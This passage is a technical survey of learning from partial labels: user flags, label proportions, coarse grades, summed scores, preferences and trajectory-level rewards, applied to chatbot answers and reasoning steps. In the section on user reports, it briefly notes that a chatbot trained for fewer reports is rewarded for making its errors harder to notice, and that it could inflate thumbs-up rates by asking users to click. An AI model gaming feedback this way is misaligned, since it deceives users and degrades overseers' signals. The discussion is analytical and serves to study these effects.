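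Assuming a particular shape for a curve can seem to determine $c$ without an audit. Suppose readers flag 10%, 25% and 40% of sentences with zero, one and two warning signs, and $c$ is the same for all three groups. A logistic model assumes that each extra warning sign multiplies the odds of being bad by the same factor. The rates fit this assumption only if they are doubled, which gives true rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, with odds of 1/4, 1 and 4. Under this model, $c$ must therefore be 0.5. The calculation needs only the ratios of the three flag rates, so it would also work for presence-only records.

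Now suppose the middle kind is actually bad 44% of the time instead of 50%. The flag rates become 10%, 22% and 40%, and the logistic model fits them exactly with estimated true rates of 13%, 28% and 51%. The estimate for the worst kind has fallen from 80% to 51%, although its true rate has not changed. More data would not correct this error, and checking the fit would not reveal it because the fit is perfect.

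This supports Hastie and Fithian's objection, since the answer depends on the precise curve, which nothing in the data justifies. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone later found, in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, that a closely related method often failed to give reliable estimates even when its stated conditions held. Their alternative still requires outside knowledge, though less than the prevalence itself.

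### When some faults are easier to notice

A constant $c$ is unlikely when people flag what they happen to notice. As *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out, the labelled positives may be the more obvious ones. Suppose half of all sentences are prone to subtle errors and half to obvious ones.

| Kind of sentence | True rate | $c$ | Flag rate | Estimate from the prevalence and a constant $c$ |
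|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to subtle errors | 60% | 0.2 | 12% | 32% |
| Prone to obvious errors | 20% | 0.9 | 18% | 48% |

The flag rates put the two kinds of sentences in the wrong order, and so do the estimates in the last column, even though they use the correct prevalence of 40%. Sentences prone to subtle errors are three times as likely to be bad, but their errors are 4.5 times less likely to be flagged, so the ranking reverses.

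Bekker and Davis describe a case in which the ranking is preserved: items that are more likely to be bad are also more likely to be flagged if they are bad. Both probabilities then rise together, and so does their product. This would hold if the errors people miss were mainly in sentences that are usually fine. It fails if a fluent style makes people miss errors in the kinds of sentence that have the most of them.

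In Weng and Engelhard's simulations, a model that took every missing diagnosis as a sign of health had an AUC of 0.90 when the timing of the diagnosis did not depend on the patient's measurements, and 0.75 when the patients most likely to have the condition tended to be diagnosed late.

We can recover the ranking if we know what influences flagging and it doesn't also influence errors. Suppose that readers pay more attention to the top of an answer, and that position has no other effect. They flag 12% of quotations and 6% of dates at the top, and 4% of quotations and 2% of dates at the bottom. Comparing sentences in the same position shows that quotations are wrong twice as often as dates. The raw flag rates would make a date at the top look more likely to be wrong than a quotation at the bottom. The actual error rates remain unknown, because error rates of 12% and 6% fit the flags as well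 as 60% and 30% do.

If $c(x)$ is known for each kind of item, using it to weight the items corrects the training data. In the experiments in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, this weighting gave better predictions than assuming that $c(x)$ is constant. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) writes $c(x)$ as the flag rate divided by the true rate. An audit could therefore provide $c(x)$, but it would have to cover each kind of sentence separately.

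The timing of flags can also help. In Weng and Engelhard's basic simulation, a model that used the time of diagnosis scored 0.89 without information about which measurements affected that time. The method needs follow-up long enough for diagnoses to level off, so that the patients still undiagnosed are healthy. Its score fell to 0.63 when a larger share of the patients with the condition were still undiagnosed at the end. Reports of errors in chatbot answers might also level off, but the remaining answers could still contain errors that nobody ever notices.

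### User reports, thumbs-up clicks and annotators who stop early

Users report a fault only if they read the sentence, recognise the fault and take the trouble to report it. Recognising a wrong drug dose may take expertise that recognising an insult does not, so a low report rate is much weaker evidence about doses than about insults. Training a chatbot to attract fewer reports also rewards it for making errors harder to notice. In the example above, if $c$ fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the report rate for a kind of sentence with a true error rate of 20% would fall from 18% to 4%, with no change in the number of errors.

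A thumbs-up is a positive-only label for good answers. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives the example of "liking" a product on a social network that has no way to record a negative judgement. The rate of thumbs-up clicks is the share of good answers multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user clicks. A chatbot could raise this rate by giving better answers or by asking users to click.

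A second button, "I checked this and found nothing wrong", would remove much of the ambiguity about unflagged sentences. The share of checked sentences of one kind that are flagged is the true error rate for that kind, provided that checkers don't miss errors and don't choose which sentences to check based on whether they contain errors. The first condition matters most for subtle errors, which a checker may read and approve.

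Annotators who stop at the first wrong step, as Lightman and colleagues' did, label every step up to and including that one and none after it. Suppose that each step of a five-step solution is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The annotator reaches the last step in 66% of solutions, so counting unlabelled steps as correct would give an estimated error rate of 6.6% for the last step, while leaving them out gives the correct 10%.

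If a mistake makes further mistakes more likely, we cannot estimate by how much from the labels, because no step after a mistake gets a label. The missing labels do no harm when the items are prefixes, since every prefix that contains the first error is bad. All of this assumes that annotators find the first error. If they sometimes miss it, even the steps they checked have positive-only labels.

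### Categories that merge different items

Grades and broad categories do give every item a label, but several fine labels share each one. In the model of Fotakis and colleagues, annotators may divide the fine labels into sets in different ways, called *partitions*, and chance decides which annotator sees which item. If two distributions of fine labels, $D^1$ and $D^2$, produce the distributions of coarse labels $D^1_\pi$ and $D^2_\pi$, the partitions are *$\alpha$-information preserving*, for some $\alpha$ above zero, if

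$$\mathrm{TV}(D^1_\pi, D^2_\pi) \ge \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(D^1, D^2)$$

for every such pair. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If half the items go to an expert on dog breeds and half to an expert on cat breeds, $\alpha$ is 1/2, because each item has an even chance of getting its exact breed.

In the grades for the four-sentence Moon answer, "good" meant no false sentences, "fair" one or two, and "poor" three or four. If every annotator uses these bands, no amount of data can separate one false sentence from two, so $\alpha$ is zero. A second group of annotators might grade half the answers more leniently, with "good" for at most one false sentence, "fair" for two or three, and "poor" for four. If the strict group rates 30% of answers good and the lenient group 40%, then 10% of answers have exactly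 one false sentence. Similar subtractions give the share of answers with every other number of false sentences.

Working through the possible differences gives $\alpha = 1/4$ for this mixture. The annotators' disagreement lets us recover the fine labels, but only because we know which group gave each grade. If the data set recorded only the words "good", "fair" and "poor", we would have two independent equations for four unknown shares.

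The theorem of Fotakis and colleagues extends this from shares to training. With $k$ fine labels, an algorithm can estimate the average of any function of an item and its fine label, with values between $-1$ and 1, to within $\tau$, from about

$$\frac{k^4}{\tau^3\alpha^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

coarse labels, ignoring further logarithms, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, works from averages of this kind, so it can run on coarse labels roughly as it would on fine ones.

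The bound guarantees that a given number of labels is enough, but it is too loose to estimate how many are needed in practice. With five possible numbers of false sentences, $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\tau = 0.1$, it gives ten million labels before the logarithm is included. The subtraction above has a standard error of about two percentage points with only 1,000 answers in each group. The proof also requires the partition to be chosen independently of the item. If strict annotators get the worst answers, the difference between the two groups' shares no longer measures anything useful.

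### Grades on a continuous scale

Quality may also vary continuously, with several judgements scattered around its true value. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) study this in *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* for normally distributed values with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions. An observer sees only which cell of a partition each value falls into. Every cell is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They prove that the mean is unidentifiable only if almost every cell is a *slab* that extends infinitely both ways along the same direction.

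For example, suppose each judgement of an answer has two hidden values, for accuracy and tone. If the recorded grade depends only on accuracy, every cell is a slab in the direction of tone, so the mean tone is not identifiable. If the grade depends on the sum of the two, every cell is a slab along which accuracy rises as tone falls, and only the sum of the means is identifiable. If an annotator instead marks inaccurate answers "inaccurate" and sorts the rest into polite and rude, only the "inaccurate" cell is a slab, so both means are identifiable. The result for tone relies on tone and accuracy varying independently, because the annotator doesn't record the tone of inaccurate answers.

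The harder half of the proof starts from two different means that give the cells the same probabilities. Both means then minimise the expected negative log-likelihood, which Fotakis and colleagues had shown to be convex when the cells are convex. A convex function with two lowest points has no curvature along the line between them. The curvature in a given direction equals 1 minus the average variance that remains in that direction once we know the cell. So the remaining variance along this line must average 1, the same as before we knew the cell. Restricting these normal distributions to a convex set cannot raise the variance above 1, so almost every cell must leave it at exactly 1, and only slabs do.

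Kalavasis and colleagues also give the first algorithm for this problem that runs in polynomial time for every identifiable convex partition, if $\alpha$ is not too small. In $d$ dimensions, with $\alpha$ fixed, it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ observations to estimate the mean to within $\varepsilon$. This number grows at the same rate as it would with exact values.

### Why noisy judgements reveal more than perfect ones

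On a single quality scale, a slab would have to be the whole line, so even a pass mark makes the mean identifiable. Suppose an answer's quality is $q$, the pass mark is $t$, and each judge's error is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q-t}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If $\sigma = 1$, a pass rate of 50% puts the answer at the pass mark, 84% puts it one unit above and 98% about two units above. Judges without any error would pass all three (if a tie counts as a pass), so their verdicts would reveal only which side of the mark each answer is on.

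The benefit requires many judgements with independent errors. Asking one judge the same question a hundred times may only repeat the same error. The benefit also shrinks far from the pass mark. For an answer one unit above the mark, it takes about 2.3 times as many pass-or-fail verdicts as exact noisy scores to reach the same precision. At three units above, it takes about 69 times as many, and there is an 87% chance that a hundred judges would all pass the answer.

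Noise helps with rounded ratings for the same reason. If judges rate an answer of quality 3.7 in whole stars and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all give it 4, and the average is 3.98. With a standard deviation of 0.5, enough judges give it 3 or 5 to bring the average to 3.70. Kalavasis and colleagues note that replacing each cell with a fixed value, such as its centre, and then averaging can leave an error as large as the cells, and more data does not remove this error.

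These magnitudes depend on the noise as much as on the answer. If $\sigma$ is unknown, a pass rate of 84% shows only that the answer is one standard deviation above the mark, which could be a whole unit or a tenth of one. If $\sigma$ is the same for every answer, we can still compare distances and say, for example, that one answer is twice as far above the mark as another. A second grade boundary at a known distance from the first lets us work out $\sigma$. If 84% of judges put an answer above one mark and 50% put it above another mark one unit higher, then $\sigma$ is 1. With ordinary grades, we don't know the distances between boundaries. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether efficient estimation is possible in several dimensions when the variances and correlations are unknown.

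The shape of the noise matters mainly for extreme pass rates. Logistic errors with the same standard deviation would change the distance for an 84% pass rate only from 1 to 0.92, but the distance for a 99.87% pass rate from 3 to 3.6.

If $\sigma$ differs between answers, even the ranking can be wrong, much as it can when some faults are easier to notice than others. An answer one unit above the pass mark passes 69% of the time if its judges are divided ($\sigma = 2$). An answer only half a unit above the mark passes 98% of the time if it is easy to judge ($\sigma = 0.25$).

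## Proofs about totals, proportions and preferences

Counts of false sentences are enough to find the error rate of an extra date, even if the date is wrong only in answers with another error, because adding the date raises the average count by exactly its error rate. Presence labels were not enough in this case. Totals can therefore be used to find an item's contribution without clean bags or independent errors, although other conditions must hold.

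### Solving for the value of each type of item

Suppose there are finitely many types of sentence, every sentence of type $j$ adds the same amount $v_j$ to an answer's quality, and annotators record the sum. If answer $i$ contains $N_{ij}$ sentences of type $j$, its total is

$$T_i = \sum_j N_{ij}v_j.$$

Each answer gives one linear equation. These equations determine all the values if and only if the matrix $N$ has *full column rank*, meaning that no column of counts is a weighted sum of the others.

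| Answer | Definitions | Examples | Warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Answers A, B and C are enough to find the value of each sentence type. Their totals add up to 12 and include each type twice, so one sentence of each type is worth 6 altogether. Subtracting each answer's total from 6 gives the value of the type it lacks, which is 2 for a warning, 3 for a definition and 1 for an example.

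The totals for answers A, B and D don't determine the three values, because D contains exactly what A and B contain together, so its total adds no information. Values of 3, 1 and 2 for a definition, an example and a warning fit these totals, but so do 1, 3 and 0, and more generally $3+t$, $1-t$ and $2+t$ for any number $t$. The totals still determine some comparisons. For example, subtracting B's total from A's cancels the example and shows that a definition is worth one point more than a warning, whatever $t$ is.

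Averages work just as well as totals when we know how many items each bag has. Random errors in the totals don't affect identifiability if they average out to zero, but they do increase the number of labels we need for an accurate estimate. If a data set had thousands of answers like A and B and only one like C, the estimate of $t$ would depend on a single annotator's total.

Real sentences rarely repeat, so a model has to score them from their features. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model fitted to bag averages by maximum likelihood converges to the true scoring function if every item has normally distributed noise with the same variance and the items' values are independent given their features. They warn that data collected group by group may violate the independence assumption, making the method only an approximation.

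### Recovering an item's rate from the shares of its bags

Label proportions have a simple solution when the items in a bag are independent draws from one population. Let $p$ be the base rate, or prevalence, of positive items, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an item with features $x$ is positive. In a bag of $k$ items that includes $x$, the other $k-1$ items are positive at the base rate, so the expected share $\alpha$ is

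$$E[\alpha \mid x] = \frac{\eta(x) + (k-1)p}{k}.$$

Rearranging gives the item's own rate:

$$\eta(x) = k\,E[\alpha \mid x] - (k-1)p.$$

With $k = 10$ and $p = 0.3$, an item with a rate of 0.9 appears in bags with an average share of 0.36, and an item with a rate of 0.1 appears in bags with an average share of 0.28. Multiplying each share by 10 and subtracting 2.7 recovers the item's rate.

*Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) turns this formula into a training method. Each item in a bag gets a weight of $k(\alpha-p)+p$ as a positive example and 1 minus that weight as a negative example. In a bag of ten with a share of 0.4 and $p = 0.3$, every item counts as 1.3 of a positive and −0.3 of a negative. These weights can't be read as probabilities for a single item, but on average they give the same loss as the true labels would. The method therefore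 works with any loss function and any kind of model.

A second method trains the model to make the observed count likely. Shukla and colleagues calculate the exact probability of a given count without listing every way to label the items. Their algorithm takes the items one at a time and updates the probability of having seen no positives so far, one positive, two, and so on. For 20 positives among 40 items, this takes about 800 steps.

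### What larger bags cost

The gap between the two average shares in the example is 0.08 in bags of ten and 0.008 in bags of 100. The shares also vary less in large bags, which partly offsets the smaller gap. For the gap to reach twice its standard error, each of the two items must appear in about 25 bags of ten or about 260 bags of 100. If each makes up 1% of all items, that takes 250 bags of ten (2,500 items) or 260 bags of 100 (26,000 items). The number of items needed therefore grows with bag size, while the number of labels, one per bag, hardly changes.

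Presence labels would do much worse here. In bags of ten, the item with a rate of 0.9 would be in a clean bag 0.4% of the time, and the item with a rate of 0.1 would be in one 3.6% of the time. Fewer than one in a quadrillion bags of 100 would be clean.

A training method can still make poor use of the information in the shares. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* shows that its estimates vary more as bags get larger, and *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) proves that this variance is a problem even for a perfect model and bags of two. Suppose half of all items are positive and the model labels every item correctly. The weights then put the model's estimated error at −0.5 on bags whose two items have the same label and 0.5 on mixed bags. These estimates average to the correct value of zero, but the average needs about 2,500 bags to reach a standard error of 0.01.

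Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, remove this variation for the square loss, the squared difference between a prediction and the true label. If $h(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for an item and $\bar h$ is its average prediction over all items, their loss for a bag is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(k(\alpha-p)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(h(x_i)-\bar h\bigr)\right)^2+(\bar h-p)^2.$$

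The large bracket compares the bag's surplus of positives over the base rate with the surplus the model predicted. For independent items, the variance of a sum of $k$ errors is $k$ times the variance of one error, so dividing by $k$ gives the variance for a single item. The last term adds the square of the average error. This variance plus the squared average error equals the expected square loss on single items. A perfect model now gets a loss of zero on every bag.

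The table compares the resulting bounds with earlier ones. The target $\beta$ is how much the model's expected loss may exceed that of the best rule in the family it chooses from. If the family includes the true rates, a $\beta$ of 0.01 means predicted rates are typically off by about 0.1. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

| Result | Setting | Items | With $k=10$, $\beta=0.01$ |
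|---|---|---|---|
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2023) | any bounded loss | $k^2/\beta^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* | square loss, some rule in the family makes no errors | $k^3/\beta$ | 100,000 |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2025) | square loss, any family | $k/\beta^2$ | 100,000 |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2025) | square loss, the family includes the true rates | $k/\beta$ | 1,000 |

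The 2025 paper also shows that no algorithm can improve on $k/\beta$ items in general, except by a constant factor. It constructs two rules with the same average rate that no algorithm can reliably tell apart with fewer items. If two rules predict different average rates, counting all the positives may separate them, and the number of items this takes doesn't depend on the bag size. The matching upper and lower bounds for two rules require $k$ to be at least of order $1/\beta$.

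All these bounds assume that bags don't overlap and that items are grouped at random. The 2025 bounds for general families also assume a finite number of candidate rules, mainly to keep the proof simple. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) proves the same dependence on $k$ for many other losses, including the logarithmic loss that most neural networks use, and also covers items with $c$ possible grades. The bounds often don't depend on $c$ if a bag's label lists how many items got each grade, but the excess loss grows as $c^2$ if the label gives only the sum of the grades.

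Since the number of items grows in proportion to $k$ and each label covers $k$ items, the number of labels stays roughly constant. In these bounds, the share for a whole bag is therefore about as useful as the label of a single item. This is inefficient if an annotator has to check every item anyway, but much of this research concerns online advertising, where browser privacy rules let advertisers see how many people bought something but not who did.

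Accuracy on shares can also be misleading. A model that gives every item the base rate of 0.3 can't distinguish between items, but its predicted share is typically off by only 0.14 in bags of ten and 0.05 in bags of 100. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (Singh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with enough random bags of size $k$, a model's squared error on items is at most $16k$ times its squared error on bags, unless the item error is already below a chosen threshold. The paper also shows by example that some growth in this factor with bag size is unavoidable.

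### When the items in a bag are related

If the items that accompany $x$ have an average rate of $r(x)$ instead of $p$, the formula for independent items returns

$$\eta(x) + (k-1)\bigl(r(x)-p\bigr).$$

Suppose the base error rate is 30%, and a sentence that is wrong only 10% of the time tends to appear in answers whose other sentences are wrong 40% of the time. If the answers have ten sentences each, the formula gives that sentence an error rate of 100%.

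If each type of sentence has the same error rate in every answer, we can avoid this mistake by fitting all the types at once, as in the table of definitions, examples and warnings. The types can then appear together in any combination, provided that the matrix has full column rank. But a type's error rate may vary between answers. Suppose answers to easy questions have two citations and eight explanations, and 5% of the citations and 10% of the explanations are wrong. Answers to hard questions have eight citations and two explanations, and 25% of the citations and 30% of the explanations are wrong. The average numbers of errors per answer are then 0.9 and 2.6. Fitting one error rate per type gives two equations with a unique solution, which matches both averages exactly. The fitted error rates are 32% for citations and 3% for explanations, although citations are wrong less often than explanations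 on both kinds of question.

Social scientists call this mistake the *ecological fallacy*, the use of an association between groups as evidence of an association between individuals. Robinson demonstrated it in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) with data from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a positive correlation (0.118). But the correlation between the percentage of people born abroad and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across the Census Bureau's nine large regions. The sign could change like this only if illiteracy rates within the two groups were lower in places with more immigrants.

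Even when the correlation for groups has the right sign, its size may be badly wrong. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the nine regions. Robinson showed that the correlation for groups can equal the one for individuals only if the association within areas is, on average, at least as strong as in the whole population. He thought all the available evidence was against this.

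A group's totals don't determine how traits combine within it. In New England, 76,000 of 6,702,000 people were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals allow any illiteracy rate from 0% to 100% among Black people, but they put the rate among white people between 2.5% and 3.7%, because at most 76,000 of the illiterate people could have been Black. The actual rates were about 5% for Black people and 3.6% for white people. Such bounds need no assumptions, but they are informative only about types that make up most of a group, or about groups in which nearly all the items are good or nearly all are bad.

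Getting further requires an assumption or a different design. In the citation example, comparing answers to questions of the same difficulty is enough. If some answers to easy questions had five citations and five explanations, they would contain 0.75 errors on average. Combined with the 0.9 for the original mixture, this gives the correct rates of 5% and 10%. This works only if we know what makes the rates vary, and we may not be able to tell from the totals that we have missed something. We can also take sentences from many answers, shuffle them into random batches and have people count the errors in each batch. The shuffling guarantees that the independence assumption holds. This method suits claims that people can check out of context, but not steps of an argument. Singh and colleagues add item labels from a second population with a different mix of items. They assume that an item with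 given features has the same chance of each label in both populations.

### Preferences between responses whose scores are sums

A preference gives even less information than a total, because under the Bradley-Terry model it depends only on the difference between two totals. The rank condition then applies to differences in composition. Answers A, B and C each have two sentences, so adding 10 to the value of every type adds 20 to each total and changes no preference. As with single items, an added constant remains undetermined. The comparisons can show that a definition is worth two points more than an example, but not whether either improves an answer.

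Comparing answers of different lengths can remove this constant. If people also compare answer A with its definition alone, the difference in score is the value of the example, and the other values follow. But this comparison can't separate the value of the example from a preference for longer answers. Any such preference becomes part of every sentence's score.

Even the inferred size of a score difference depends on how often people choose the lower-scoring response. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones, as with the pass marks. If people always chose the response with the higher total, doubling all the scores would not change any choice. The Bradley-Terry model can convert choice frequencies into score differences only by assuming a precise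 pattern of mistakes.

### Moving credit between the steps of a trace

When the items are steps of a reasoning trace, a step's score may depend on all the steps before it. This creates an ambiguity that no number of totals or preferences between complete traces can remove. Let $h_0$ be the question, let $h_t$ be the prefix that ends with step $t$, and choose any function $f$ that gives each prefix a number. Change the score $r_t$ of each step to

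$$r'_t = r_t + f(h_t) - f(h_{t-1}).$$

When we sum over the $n$ steps of a trace, each intermediate value of $f$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total changes only by $f(h_n)-f(h_0)$, which is zero if $f$ has the same value at both ends.

Suppose the three steps of a solution have the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Let $f$ be 0.7 after the first step and zero at every other point. The scores become 0.9, −0.2 and 0.3, and the total is still 1. Both sets of scores fit every label, but the first makes the first step the weakest of the three, while the second makes it the best and suggests that the second step did harm.

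This is also the only ambiguity in exact totals. If two ways of scoring steps give every complete trace the same total, let $f$ be the difference between their running totals after each step. Then $f$ is zero before the first step and after the last, and its change at each step is the difference between the two step scores. Since $f$ can take any values in between, we can give all the steps before the last whatever scores we like and let the last step make up the total, so 0, 0 and 1 would also fit. Requiring scores between 0 and 1 narrows the choice but still allows 0.7, 0 and 0.3.

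Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for decision problems with finitely many states, where later rewards count for less. They call the change *potential shaping*. Exact totals for complete trajectories determine the rewards up to potential shaping with $f=0$ at the start, except for steps that can never occur. Comparisons between complete trajectories allow $f$ to have any constant value at the start, because the same amount added to every total cancels. If people compare only answers to the same question, this constant can differ between questions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping combined with multiplication by a positive number corresponds exactly to rescaling the totals and adding a constant.

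Moving credit in this way doesn't change which complete response scores highest, and earlier work on potential shaping shows that it leaves the best policies unchanged. But it does matter when trying to identify which step was bad.

Comparisons between unfinished traces can distinguish the two scorings. After one step, the solution above has a total of 0.2 under one scoring and 0.9 under the other, so the two predict different choices between that first step and some other fragment. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible fragments, including single steps and empty ones, determine the reward of every possible step if choices follow the assumed noise model. They leave open whether this holds when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. People would also have to judge a fragment by what it has achieved so far. If they judge it by how promising it looks, their choices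 will fit scores that already include a change in prospects, which is one form that $f(h_t)-f(h_{t-1})$ can take.

Making scores depend on less of the history also reduces the ambiguity. Suppose the three steps, *a*, *b* and *c*, each have the same score wherever they appear. If a trace with only *a* and *c* has a total of 0.5 and one with only *b* and *c* has a total of 0.8, the scores must be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The alternative scores of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.3 would give totals of 1.2 and 0.1. Shifting credit from *b* to *a* in one trace changes their scores in every other trace where they appear, so the rank condition applies again. The same is true when steps share features instead of repeating exactly.

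Shared features don't remove the ambiguity if every complete trace has the same amount of some feature. Suppose every solution to a pair of simultaneous equations eliminates one unknown exactly once. Any bonus for the elimination step then raises every total equally, so preferences between complete solutions can't determine what that step is worth.

The restriction can also cause errors, because the quality of a step often depends on what came before it. "So $x = 5$" is correct after $2x = 10$ and wrong after $3x = 12$, so a model that gave the sentence the same score in both places would be wrong in one of them. A model that reads the whole prefix can score the two cases differently, but it can also represent every choice of $f$. In practice, a neural network tends to give similar prefixes similar scores, which may favour some of these choices over others. That tendency comes from the network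 and its training, so a perfect fit to the totals is no evidence that the model has assigned credit to the right steps.

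## Proofs about sequences of steps: what outcome labels cost

Someone who only wants a system that produces good complete solutions may not mind if the scores credit the wrong steps, as long as the totals are right. Most of the theory of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards how to act, is likewise only about finding a good *policy*, a rule that picks the next action in the current *state*. A language model that writes solutions step by step is a policy. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps, each step earns a reward, and the *value* of a policy is its average total reward.

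The theorems below mostly concern *offline* learning, which uses existing traces from another policy. How much we can learn from them about a new policy depends on their *coverage*. Each action in each state has a ratio: the probability that the new policy reaches that state and takes that action, divided by the same probability for the old policy. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest of these ratios, so a larger $C$ means worse coverage. If the new policy takes a certain step in half of its solutions and the data contain it in 5%, then $C$ is at least 10.

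### Fitting step rewards to totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse the most obvious method. Choose the step rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, by least squares, and then treat them as the true rewards. Suppose the totals are exact and lie between 0 and 1, there are $n$ traces, and the true reward function is one of $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidates. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most a constant times

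$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$n$ has to grow as $H^3C$ to keep the error fixed, so traces with twice as many steps require eight times as many labels. An engineer can fit the rewards on half the data, fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and run any offline algorithm that requires step rewards. The data then has to cover every policy the algorithm might choose. A pessimistic variant, which rates each policy by the least favourable model that still fits the data, needs coverage only of the best policy.

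The theorem guarantees the values of policies but not the correctness of any single step score. A fit that moved credit between steps, as in the earlier three-step example, would satisfy the theorem and still mark a good step as harmful.

It isn't obvious why errors that cancel in the old traces should also cancel in new ones. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out, and the data contain all four combinations. If the fitted totals are right for all four, both routes in must have the same error, say +0.3, and both routes out must have the opposite error, −0.3. A new policy can then combine the routes in different proportions and its totals will still be right. The proof extends this argument to every state that appears often enough in the data, and $C$ limits how often the new policy can reach the other states.

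For this reason, the bound depends on the coverage of single steps rather than whole traces, which can be exponentially worse. If each trace in the data has 20 steps, with one of two actions chosen at random at each step, the ratio is 2 for a single action but $2^{20}$, about a million, for a complete trace.

The argument relies on different sequences of steps reaching the same state. If the state is everything written so far, two traces that start differently never reach the same state, and covering the last state means covering the whole trace. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that their coefficient then essentially reduces to the one for complete traces, as it does when a language model's actions are single tokens. The favorable result therefore applies to written reasoning only if a shorter description, such as the current equation and the goal, contains everything relevant to the remaining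 steps.

### Advantages and Q-values as step scores

Many systems estimate step scores by letting a solver finish the problem from that point several times and recording how often it succeeds. The result is an estimate of the *Q-value*, the total reward that a solver $\mu$ can expect from this action onwards. The *advantage* subtracts what $\mu$ could already expect before the action:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s),$$

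where $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected total from state $s$. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantages of any solver, even a weak one, can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Q-values can change it, and they give an example with two moves.

The first move leads to $b$ or $c$ and earns nothing. At $b$, the better second move earns 1 and the worse one 0. At $c$, the better one earns 2/3 and the worse one 1/2. The solver $\mu$ first goes to $b$, and it would pick the worse second move at either $b$ or $c$.

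| | True reward | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move, to $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First move, to $c$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better second move at $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better second move at $c$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Total through $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total through $c$ | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to $c$ and loses a third of the possible reward. The sum counts the reward at $c$ twice, once in the Q-value of the move to $c$ and again in the Q-value of the move made there. Advantages avoid this double counting because they credit the second move only with its improvement over what $\mu$ would have earned from $c$. The sum of advantages always equals the true total reward minus a constant, so using advantages is one of the many ways to move credit between steps.

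The advantages in the table are still a poor guide to the first move on its own. Going to $b$ is right for anyone who plays well afterwards, but its advantage is 0, while that of going to $c$ is 1/2. Choosing each step by its own advantage therefore fails here, just as choosing by Q-value does, because the two differ only by a constant in any one state. The guarantee covers policies that maximise the whole sum, and it assumes that we can estimate the advantages well, which requires new attempts from intermediate points as well as labels on finished traces.

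### What noisy totals cost

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find the exact price of summed rewards, apart from logarithms. They let each step earn up to 1, so that totals go up to $H$, and they require the label to be correct only on average. Their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^4C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

traces to find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. On the same scale, the pessimistic method of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie has a bound of order $H^5C/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in general. Their difficult case has only two actions per step, $C$ of at most 2 and no uncertainty about where an action leads.

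A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. Suppose a trace has a true total of $T$, and a grader marks it $H$ with probability $T/H$ and 0 otherwise. The marks are right on average, but their standard deviation can be about $H/2$. To judge one step, we compare the average marks of the traces that took each action there. With $n$ traces split evenly, the difference has a standard error of about $H/\sqrt{n}$, so we can't detect smaller differences between the actions. If we choose wrongly at all $H$ steps, we lose up to about $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, which equals $\varepsilon$ when $n = H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

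For 20 steps and a loss of 1 point out of 20, this gives 160,000 traces, ignoring constants. If the grader marked every step separately, the same calculation would give $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, or 400. Ren and Xie compare their result with an earlier lower bound for step rewards, $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ or 8,000, which allows for problems where the algorithm must also learn what each action leads to. Most of the 160,000 traces are needed because the label is noisy. With exact totals, 21 well-chosen traces would be enough to solve for the 20 differences.

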